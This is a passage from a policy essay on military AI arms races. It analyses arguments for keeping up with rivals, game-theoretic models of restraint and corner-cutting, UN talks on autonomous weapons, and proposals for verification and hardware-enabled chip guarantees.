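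*The Technological Republic* (2025), a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, goes further and argues that the West's future depends on America having the best weapons in the world. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, which drew 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). One point is that AI weapons will be built regardless, so the only question is "who will build them and for what purpose" (quoted in DW, 2026, *Palantir*). *Deep dive*, from the newsletter International Intrigue, describes this as possibly the least controversial line in the document, since AI weapons are already in use. Mensch compared AI with nuclear weapons in April 2026, and added in May that Europe's adversaries already have AI.

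These statements leave several steps unspoken. Written out in full, the case for keeping up needs five premises:

1. Rivals have military AI or soon will.
2. Nobody can reverse its spread.
3. Rivals will exploit whichever side is weaker.
4. Only a matching capability protects a state from this.
5. Matching does not provoke something worse.

Palantir's statement about who will build the weapons covers only the first two claims. Both are largely true of drones, targeting software and published models, but less true of advanced chips and trained units. The rest of the argument depends on the other three claims, which Karp mostly asserts without support.

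Karp and Zamiska also ask for the best weapons in the world, which is more than keeping up. Two states can keep up with each other, but they can't both have the best weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this the first of their three objections to a race between the United States and China. They argue that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States.

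### Does weakness invite attack?

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The promises did not protect Ukraine, though it might never have been able to use the warheads, because Moscow controlled the launch codes.

Palantir draws a similar lesson from Germany, arguing that the country's disarmament after 1945 went too far and contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The dates fit this argument badly, because West Germany had nearly half a million soldiers in the 1980s and the deep cuts came after the Cold War. And although Germany had let its army run down, Russia attacked Ukraine, which, unlike Germany, wasn't in NATO.

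A rival is most likely to exploit a weak state when it has something to gain and expects nobody to help the victim. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, but when rebels backed by Nicaragua crossed the border in 1955, other American states came to its aid, and the United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each.

The size of a state's lag also matters. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would give that advantage over a nuclear power only if it took away that power's ability to retaliate. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as steam power did, other states could probably stay roughly level. A six-month lag in AI therefore does not expose a nuclear-armed country to attack, but falling behind is much riskier for a country with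 no nuclear weapons, no allies and a hostile neighbour.

### Does protection require matching?

Armed forces often counter a weapon with a different kind of weapon or tactic. In 1917 German submarines were sinking British merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them. Britain grouped the ships into convoys escorted by warships, and losses fell. More British submarines would have done little good. Ukraine began the present war with almost no navy, yet it sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles, used uncrewed boats to drive most of the fleet away from Crimea, and reopened its own ports to grain ships.

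The same can apply to AI. An army that faces fast targeting software can scatter its units, move them often and set out decoys. It can also hang nets over roads to catch small drones. None of this requires a leading AI model, and most of it doesn't threaten anyone.

Mensch's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this objection more than his own argument. Nine states have nuclear weapons and more than 180 do not. Many of those without them rely on an ally or have no enemy likely to attack. Sweden had the means to build a bomb and gave up the attempt in the 1960s. If AI resembles nuclear weapons, most states don't need to build it themselves.

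Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe needs "AI latency" rather than AI sovereignty. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power could build a bomb fairly quickly but has chosen not to. Japan, with its reactors, plutonium and engineers, is the usual example. A state that took this approach to a military AI system might keep the engineers, the computing power and a tested design, but field the system only if a rival did. This is much cheaper than racing, but it works only if the state gets enough warning and its forces can learn to use the system in time.

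Supporters of keeping up can reply that some defences have to use AI. If fifty drones arrive from different directions, a crew can't aim at each one, so the interceptors need software nearly as good as the attackers'. Engineers who protect a network want a model that finds the network's flaws before the enemy's model does. They also need to practise against realistic attacks, which means building attack tools. A defensive strategy therefore reduces the number of systems a state has to match, but the state still has to match some.

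### Does matching provoke something worse?

In Richardson's equations, each side's build-up raises the other's, which is one reason to expect that a military AI arms race might make conflict less stable. Rendall and colleagues add that rivals may misjudge who is ahead. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its systems, so both governments could go to war expecting to win.

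Wargames suggest another danger, which is that the losing side will attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. Even careful, well-run AI programmes often failed because a state that had fallen behind started a conflict to stop its rival from becoming permanently dominant. The organisers describe what they saw but give no rates, and players in a game risk nothing by starting a war. Still, the result counts more against Karp and Zamiska's wish for superiority than against keeping up, because the players attacked when they were about to lose for good, and a rival that only draws level gives them less reason to fear that. In practice, a government that sees a rival catching up may not know whether it intends to stop there.

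Some experts think that racing could be the safer course. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains differing views on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people across most mental tasks. If the uncertain period is worse, there is a case for getting through it quickly. That case is weak if the resulting AI is unsafe. This is the third danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which both governments hurry and could lose control of what they build.

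### When restraint pays

Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to build an AI system. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both build, each gets 2, because they have spent the money and are no safer. A state that holds back while its rival builds gets 0. Whether both have reason to hold back then depends on what a state gets by building when its rival does not.

| Our choice | Our payoff if the rival holds back | Our payoff if the rival builds |
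|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build, if a lead is very valuable | 5 | 2 |
| Build, if a lead is less valuable | 3 | 2 |

If a lead is worth 5, each state builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, as in the earlier example of two rivals. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a lead is worth only 3, a state does best to hold back when its rival does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Holding back is better when *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 3.2 and building 2.8. If *q* is 50 per cent, holding back is worth 2 and building 2.5, so two governments that both want restraint may still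 build because neither trusts the other enough.

Karp claims that adversaries will proceed, which means that *q*, the probability that a rival holds back, is close to zero. If he is right, a state should build in either game, because when its rival builds, it gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. His critics have to show that some rivals would hold back, or that an agreement could persuade them to.

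They can also question whether a lead is worth 5. Part of the argument for keeping up is that nobody can stop military AI from spreading, but if so, no lead will last long. Arbel and Tokson add that a race would give rivals more reason to spy. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, points out that earlier predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority proved wrong. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the first atomic bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own, but it took four.

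The reply is that a short lead can be enough in a war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs within a month of its first test, and Japan surrendered days later. An army whose drones get through enemy jamming for three months can take ground and keep it after the enemy catches up. A lead may therefore be worth more to a state at war than to the same state in peacetime, when it would mostly gain a few expensive months ahead of its rivals.

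Verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing, can change a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a state that builds secretly has a two-thirds chance of being discovered, and that its rival then builds as well, so that both get 2. Secret building now yields 5 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Discovery also protects a state that holds back while its rival cheats, because it now has a two-thirds chance of getting 2 instead of always getting 0. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *q* is above 40 per cent, so the two sides need much less trust.

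Real rivals also choose more than once. If a government breaks an agreement this year, its rival may abandon restraint for the next ten, which makes cheating even less attractive. But if one side could win permanently, its rival would have no later chance to punish it. The case for restraint therefore depends as much as the case for racing on whether AI can give one side a permanent lead.

### A model of teams that cut corners

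A state can build carefully or carelessly, but the restraint game includes only the choice of whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. All three researchers worked at or with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

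Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it adds to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the extra risk matters less to it and every team cuts safety further.

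The table gives the chance of a disaster when *µ* = 2, worked out from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity reduces any danger there is, and more teams increase it. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because teams can then tell when they need to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team worries only about the runner-up. It can be careful if its lead is big, but if the lead is small, it must cut its own safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further. This happens when the leader's safety level, *s*, equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety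 level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

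These results depend on strong assumptions. The first team to finish wins the only prize, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Precautions always slow a team down. All teams are equally hostile to one another, they can't make agreements, and each picks the safety level that is best for itself given what the others do. Much military AI doesn't fit these assumptions. A race to build better drones has no finish line, and a targeting program that often picks the wrong building is both less effective and more dangerous, so its makers have a selfish reason to test it. The model most closely fits a race to superintelligence.

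Technological sovereignty could worsen that race, because there would be more teams if every large country insisted on developing its own leading model. Armstrong and colleagues would rather have groups merge and build trust, which several European states could do by sharing a project.

Their result about knowledge also seems to conflict with the case for verification. A government has less reason to build if it learns that its rival is keeping an agreement, but more reason to hurry if it learns that the rival is only a month behind. Inspectors would do the most good if they could confirm that a rival has not built a forbidden system, but not reveal how close it is to being able to build one.

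### Who says there is a race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an AI race and talk of one carry risks, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The restraint game suggests how talk could have this effect. If a leader keeps telling the public that the rival will never hold back, everyone's estimate of *q* falls, and once it is below two thirds, even states in a stag hunt will build.

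In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy, and that the real race is between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main national AI plan never mentions AGI and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because believing it could make it come true.

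The evidence that talk of a race has this effect is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

The Chinese government's intentions are also hard to know. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the government's internal debates are closed, so scholars have to infer its intentions from speeches and rules, and that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology". More importantly, AGI and military AI are different, so a country can ignore AGI while its army buys targeting software. Chinese procurement documents show that China's army wants such tools. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries are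 rivals. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt that America must race China to superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Taiwan needs better drones.

Karp's historical example supports a related worry, that an arms race can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. He ends his essay with the letter Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939, urging him to look into nuclear weapons. Einstein and his colleagues feared, with good reason at the time, that Germany would build a bomb. In late 1944 American investigators in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was almost the only scientist to leave because its original purpose had gone.

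Many people who say there is a race also sell what it requires. Karp admits that Palantir "has a stake in this debate". According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the broader charge that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly" through investments, looser rules and influence.

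Karp has a commercial interest, which he disclosed, but he could still be right about the threat. His interest probably distorts his proposed remedy more than his description of the danger, because a software company is unlikely to advise a defence ministry to buy nets, decoys and spare generators instead, or to seek a treaty. One can also accept that Europe needs military AI and reject Palantir as the supplier. On the choice of supplier, Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist who called the 22 points "Technofascism pure", wants Europe to stop working with the company.

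### Realism, true and false

The case for keeping up draws on political realism, which holds that states must depend on their own power because no world government will protect them. In paragraph 205 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo condemns "false realism", challenging people who think they are merely describing the world as it is.

As a claim about facts, the charge is partly fair. Governments do sometimes hold back and gain from it. South Africa gave up its bombs, and Britain and France stopped treating each other as possible enemies. A theory that ruled out such cases would be a poor guide to policy, but few realists hold one. In 1994 Charles Glaser argued on realist grounds that a state should sometimes prefer arms control to an arms race, because the race could leave it less secure. In his version of realism, a state should consider what its rival wants and whether defence is easier than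 attack, and it need not match every weapon.

A realist can fairly ask Leo what a government should do when its neighbour is preparing to invade, because general evidence that people can cooperate won't stop that invasion.

### The reply from states under attack

Russia is already using drones that find their own targets, so Ukraine knows that its rival isn't holding back. With *q* at zero, building is better than restraint in both versions of the game, and the payoff of 0 stands for a terrible outcome. In places that Russia occupied, its soldiers killed civilians, as at Bucha in 2022, and officials took Ukrainian children to Russia. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest over the removal of the children.

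When Russian jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, AI guidance takes over, giving Ukraine a level of accuracy that it could not easily get in any other way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and can replace lost soldiers more easily. If Ukraine gave up this software while Russia kept its own, Ukraine would lose more people and more land.

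The other objections to keeping up are also much weaker in Ukraine's case. Ukrainian talk of an AI race did not cause the invasion. Companies do profit from the war, but Ukraine would need the drones even if no company profited. A three-month lead is useful because the front moves every week.

Countries that fear they may be invaded next have a further reason not to wait. Ukraine lost about a fifth of its territory and kept fighting while it learned to build and fly drones by the million. Estonia is much smaller than the part of Ukraine that Russia occupies, so it might have no unoccupied territory left in which to learn. If Estonia waited until the danger was certain before building military AI, it could be too late, even if waiting would suit Portugal.

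This is the best case for keeping up, and it depends on having a particular enemy nearby. Within the laws of war, it justifies Ukraine in using whatever helps stop the attack. It doesn't show that Ukraine needs its own leading language model. Ukraine has chosen what to match, and it fought Russia's fleet without building one of its own. The case also doesn't settle how much a machine should decide. A person still chooses the target when an operator picks a tank and the drone's software only completes the last few hundred metres, but not when a drone searches an area and picks a target itself. Leo's demand for human control applies to the defender as much as to the invader. Ukrainian commanders who see the human as a bottleneck would answer that an army losing the war can't accept the delay.

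## What restraint states have agreed and what can be verified

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems. The laws of war still apply. An army may not attack civilians, with or without AI, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check that every new weapon is legal. Governments have also made promises, most of them voluntary.

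A state can promise to limit its research, possession, deployment or use of a weapon. For example, it could agree not to develop drones that choose their own targets, not to own them, not to station them near a border, or not to let them fire without a person's approval. It can make the promise alone, with one rival or with all other states. Nearly every commitment on military AI so far concerns use, which is the easiest limit to accept because the state keeps the weapon.

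| Commitment | What it limits | Who accepts it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Development, deployment and use, through official approval | The United States | Written internal policy |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Mainly use | 58 states by late 2024 | Written, voluntary |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | Use of nuclear weapons | The United States and China | In both governments' written accounts, voluntary |
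| A Coruña declaration (February 2026) | Mainly use | 35 states | Written, voluntary |
| UN expert group's elements (September 2026) | Mainly use | Adopted by consensus | Written, not binding |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | Use | The United States and China, by the American account | Nothing in writing |

### American policy

Directive 3000.09 regulates but does not ban weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt from this review if a person supervises them, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The word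 "appropriate" is vague enough that a commander who sends a drone to search a valley for tanks might satisfy the directive without ever seeing the tank it hits.

A state can drop a rule that binds only itself. The directive isn't law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive its requirements, although Congress has told the Pentagon to report changes to the directive. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Hegseth nonetheless announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

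### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out.

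Washington launched the declaration at a summit in The Hague, the first in a series on responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a longer "blueprint" that restored the point about nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, while the United States and China declined.

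Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit their own options against adversaries. That doesn't fully explain the fall in support, since the dilemma was much the same in 2023. Since then, the text had become more detailed and the American government had changed, and either could have discouraged some countries from signing.

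### The talks in Geneva

Votes at the UN General Assembly show broad support for rules on autonomous weapons. Its first resolution on them passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and the next by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for both. In autumn 2025 it voted against the third, which 156 states supported in committee, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). That resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), asked states to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but it can't oblige any state to give up a weapon.

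States negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the issue since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 the states got further than many had expected. On the 4th, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, an expert group adopted a report. At a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the states had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for human judgment and control to comply with the law, on measures to reduce risk, and on responsibility when something goes wrong. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of his remarks. The wording, at least,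 covers Leo's demands for human control and accountability.

The description matters because it determines which weapons a limit would cover. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone that only finishes an attack on a target its operator picked would probably fall outside that description.

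States made concessions to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed some of what was missing, including legal reviews for weapons modified after approval and limits on a system's power to change its own mission. These gaps are serious for AI because an army may update a drone's software every week. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control.

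The convention's review conference met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count of 98 states that supported or were open to this. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised so many procedural objections that the chair had to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

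The delegates gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which states only listed elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so Russia will still be able to block a treaty then.

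Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention. That worked for landmines in 1997, when governments that wanted a ban wrote one without waiting for the others. South Africa supports binding rules but warned in September against moving the talks, because the convention includes states with very different weapons and fears. States must choose between a strong text without the main military powers and a weak one with them. A strong treaty that Russia had not signed would give Estonia little protection.

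### Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. It does not rule out using AI in early-warning systems or to advise the person who decides, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

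The United States and China have agreed less in writing about AI more generally. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

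US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Without a text, neither side can show what the other accepted. One officer might take "involved" to mean approving each strike, while another might take it to mean approving a campaign of 5,000 strikes. A spoken understanding can still be useful if both leaders give matching orders to their armed forces, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

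### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can sometimes check a weapon without learning how it works. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz write that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed, and inspectors didn't have to open the missiles.

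Inspectors have no such measurement for AI. Suppose NATO and Russia agreed that a drone must wait for its operator's approval before it attacks. An inspector could find the approval step in a Russian drone's code, and the drone's crew could remove it the next day without any visible change. Confiscating the forbidden version would not help either, because people can send software by email, as the Swiss news service Swissinfo points out.

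Inspection also exposes secrets. To find out whether a drone's software can distinguish soldiers from civilians, an inspector would have to run thousands of test images through it and record its mistakes. An enemy could use that record to disguise its forces, whereas counting a nuclear missile's warheads doesn't make the missile less effective.

Even full access to a model would leave doubt about how it will behave. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside neural networks do, but Fujimoto and Benz think current methods can't yet provide proof that experts everywhere would accept. Diplomacy is also slower than AI development, so a treaty on particular AI models could be out of date before anyone signed it. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear warheads, took about a year to negotiate and expired in February 2026.

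Some parts of military AI are much easier to check than others. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Radar can track a swarm of drones, and engineers can take apart the ones that crash. Limits on hardware and visible behaviour are therefore more practical than limits on code.

### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious proposal, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is to add a second processor to each powerful AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip's work and issue statements that others could verify, or enforce a rule by blocking the chip from running. A sealed case would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

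If two rivals agreed to train no model above a certain size, for example, the processors in each data centre could certify that models trained there had stayed below the limit. The other side would check the certificate without seeing the model, the training data or the building. This would protect each side's secrets, but it would work only if both sides trusted the processors.

**Agreeing on a design** comes first. Governments could adapt existing security chips, though companies build those quickly and to resist weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. They could design a new chip together and make each engineer justify every choice, so that nobody could slip in a hidden weakness. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would carry both and lock whenever the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie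 suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which they consider bearable.

The next step is **watching production**. Inspectors from each bloc would work in the factories, and the machines might be locked so that they couldn't make any other design without the inspectors' permission. Different laboratories would test the finished processors, and a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000 would be examined much more closely. If someone secretly added *n* tampered devices and the inspectors sampled a share *p* of all devices, the chance of examining at least one tampered device would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

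| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Examining the sample would therefore be a good way to expose a secret project that needs thousands of chips, if the examination always recognises tampering. Aarne and Petrie say a spy may need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, so the sample would be nearly useless against that kind of theft. To prevent it, they rely on other safeguards, such as cameras, background checks and sending each customer a random mix of devices.

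The third task is **finding chips outside the system**. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, and national intelligence agencies would look for cheating, as they do with nuclear technology. The register would also have to cover the powerful chips that states already own, which lack a guarantee processor.

**Choosing the rules** is the last step and the political one. Under a verification agreement, the chips would only report violations and governments would decide how to respond, while under a ruleset agreement the chips would block violations. The rules could change if an agreed group of states approved each update.

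Aarne and Petrie propose "sovereignty guarantees" as one use, in which a state would assure others that its AI will not threaten their sovereignty. They weigh this against guaranteeing a balance of power. The two could conflict. For instance, equal computing power for two rivals might leave their smaller neighbours no safer, while a binding promise not to attack those neighbours would protect them even from a much stronger state.

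A sovereignty guarantee would need a rule specific enough for a chip to apply, unlike "do not threaten Estonia". A chip can confirm which approved model is running and how much computing it has used, but it can't determine whether a list of bridges is meant for repairing or bombing them. The rule would have to be something like "run only models that refuse to break into foreign power grids", and the parties would need a way to test whether a model meets it. Because people can train refusals out of a model, the chip would also have to block unapproved changes. Military planning would be harder still to restrict, because the same map and the same model can serve both attack and defence.

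The scheme also leaves out much of the AI that armies use in combat. It is designed for the most powerful chips, so it would probably exempt ordinary graphics cards and would never cover the small computers in drones. Guarantees of this kind suit the training of leading models and the largest cyber and planning systems much better than the AI used at the front in Ukraine.

### Hotlines, notice of tests and rules for drones

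Under less demanding measures, states explain what they are doing without giving anything up. Fujimoto and Benz call these confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits, and suggest they may suit the present better than arms control. The United States seems open to some of them. In September its delegate in Geneva proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence.

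The best model may be the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of collisions and harassment between their ships and aircraft. It required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and not aim weapons at each other in mock attacks. It didn't limit the size of either navy, and it needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

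Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Rivals might agree, for example, that an uncrewed aircraft must stay five kilometres from a crewed ship, broadcast a signal that marks it as autonomous, and turn back if it loses contact with its operator. Each side could watch for violations by radar and radio without inspecting the other's software. The rules would collapse in wartime, when a drone that broadcasts a signal is an easy target, but they would apply in the weeks before a war, when one drone's error could do the most harm.

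States have also agreed to give notice of tests. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead, and India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests. Notice of a large drone exercise near a border would reveal its date and place but not the drones' software. It would mainly prevent false alarms, since a neighbour that expects a swarm is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

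A hotline costs almost nothing, but it works only if someone answers. On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their regular line, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents could fail in the same way. Even if someone answers, a call could not stop two drone swarms from fighting in the first few seconds, though it could stop the generals from sending a second wave.

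In the first-strike example, these measures lower a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack. They don't change what either side would gain by attacking first. Chip guarantees might, but they would require a new supply chain and a great deal of trust, and nobody has agreed to build them. States could adopt a drone code next year. Even if it prevented only one misunderstanding, it would probably be more useful in the near term than chip guarantees, though those would be far better if they worked.

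### Whether sovereignty helps or hinders agreement

A state can make promises only about systems it controls. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in committing to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. All three could do so because each decides alone whether to launch. An army that rents a targeting system may be unable to make a comparable promise, since the supplier might change how the software ranks targets in the next update. To keep such a promise, the army would need the decision sovereignty that Wei and Shu describe, especially access to the logs and the power to refuse an update.

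Depending on American suppliers now also complicates agreement, because a state that signed the A Coruña principles and uses American software relies on a country that declined to sign them. The state would have to write the principles into its contract and hope that the supplier accepted them.

But agreements are easier to reach when few parties control the technology. In 1987 seven states began to limit exports of missile technology, and their rules affected every country that wanted to buy it. If each state had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all seven would accept it 93 per cent of the time, but 128 states would all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Governments follow allies and neighbours, so these figures are only an illustration, but the talks in Geneva also need many states to agree. Each state that starts producing autonomous weapons gains a reason to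 use the veto it already had.

National programmes could also make states less willing to admit inspectors. When a country imports a system, at least one foreign company already knows how it works. A government that built its own system to keep that knowledge from foreigners would be asked to share it with inspectors. This problem is especially serious for chip guarantees. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc alone designed the other's guarantee processors, it might hide a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips. A European ministry that had just replaced technology the United States could disable would be reluctant to install an international mechanism that could also disable its systems.

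States' positions in Geneva only partly fit this worry. Turkey, which exports armed drones, opposes a binding treaty, and India asked others not to "stigmatize" new technology. But France said in September that it could accept negotiations on an instrument, even though its military AI is more sovereign than any other European state's. Tense borders, which Turkey and India have and France doesn't, may explain the difference better than ownership of the technology.

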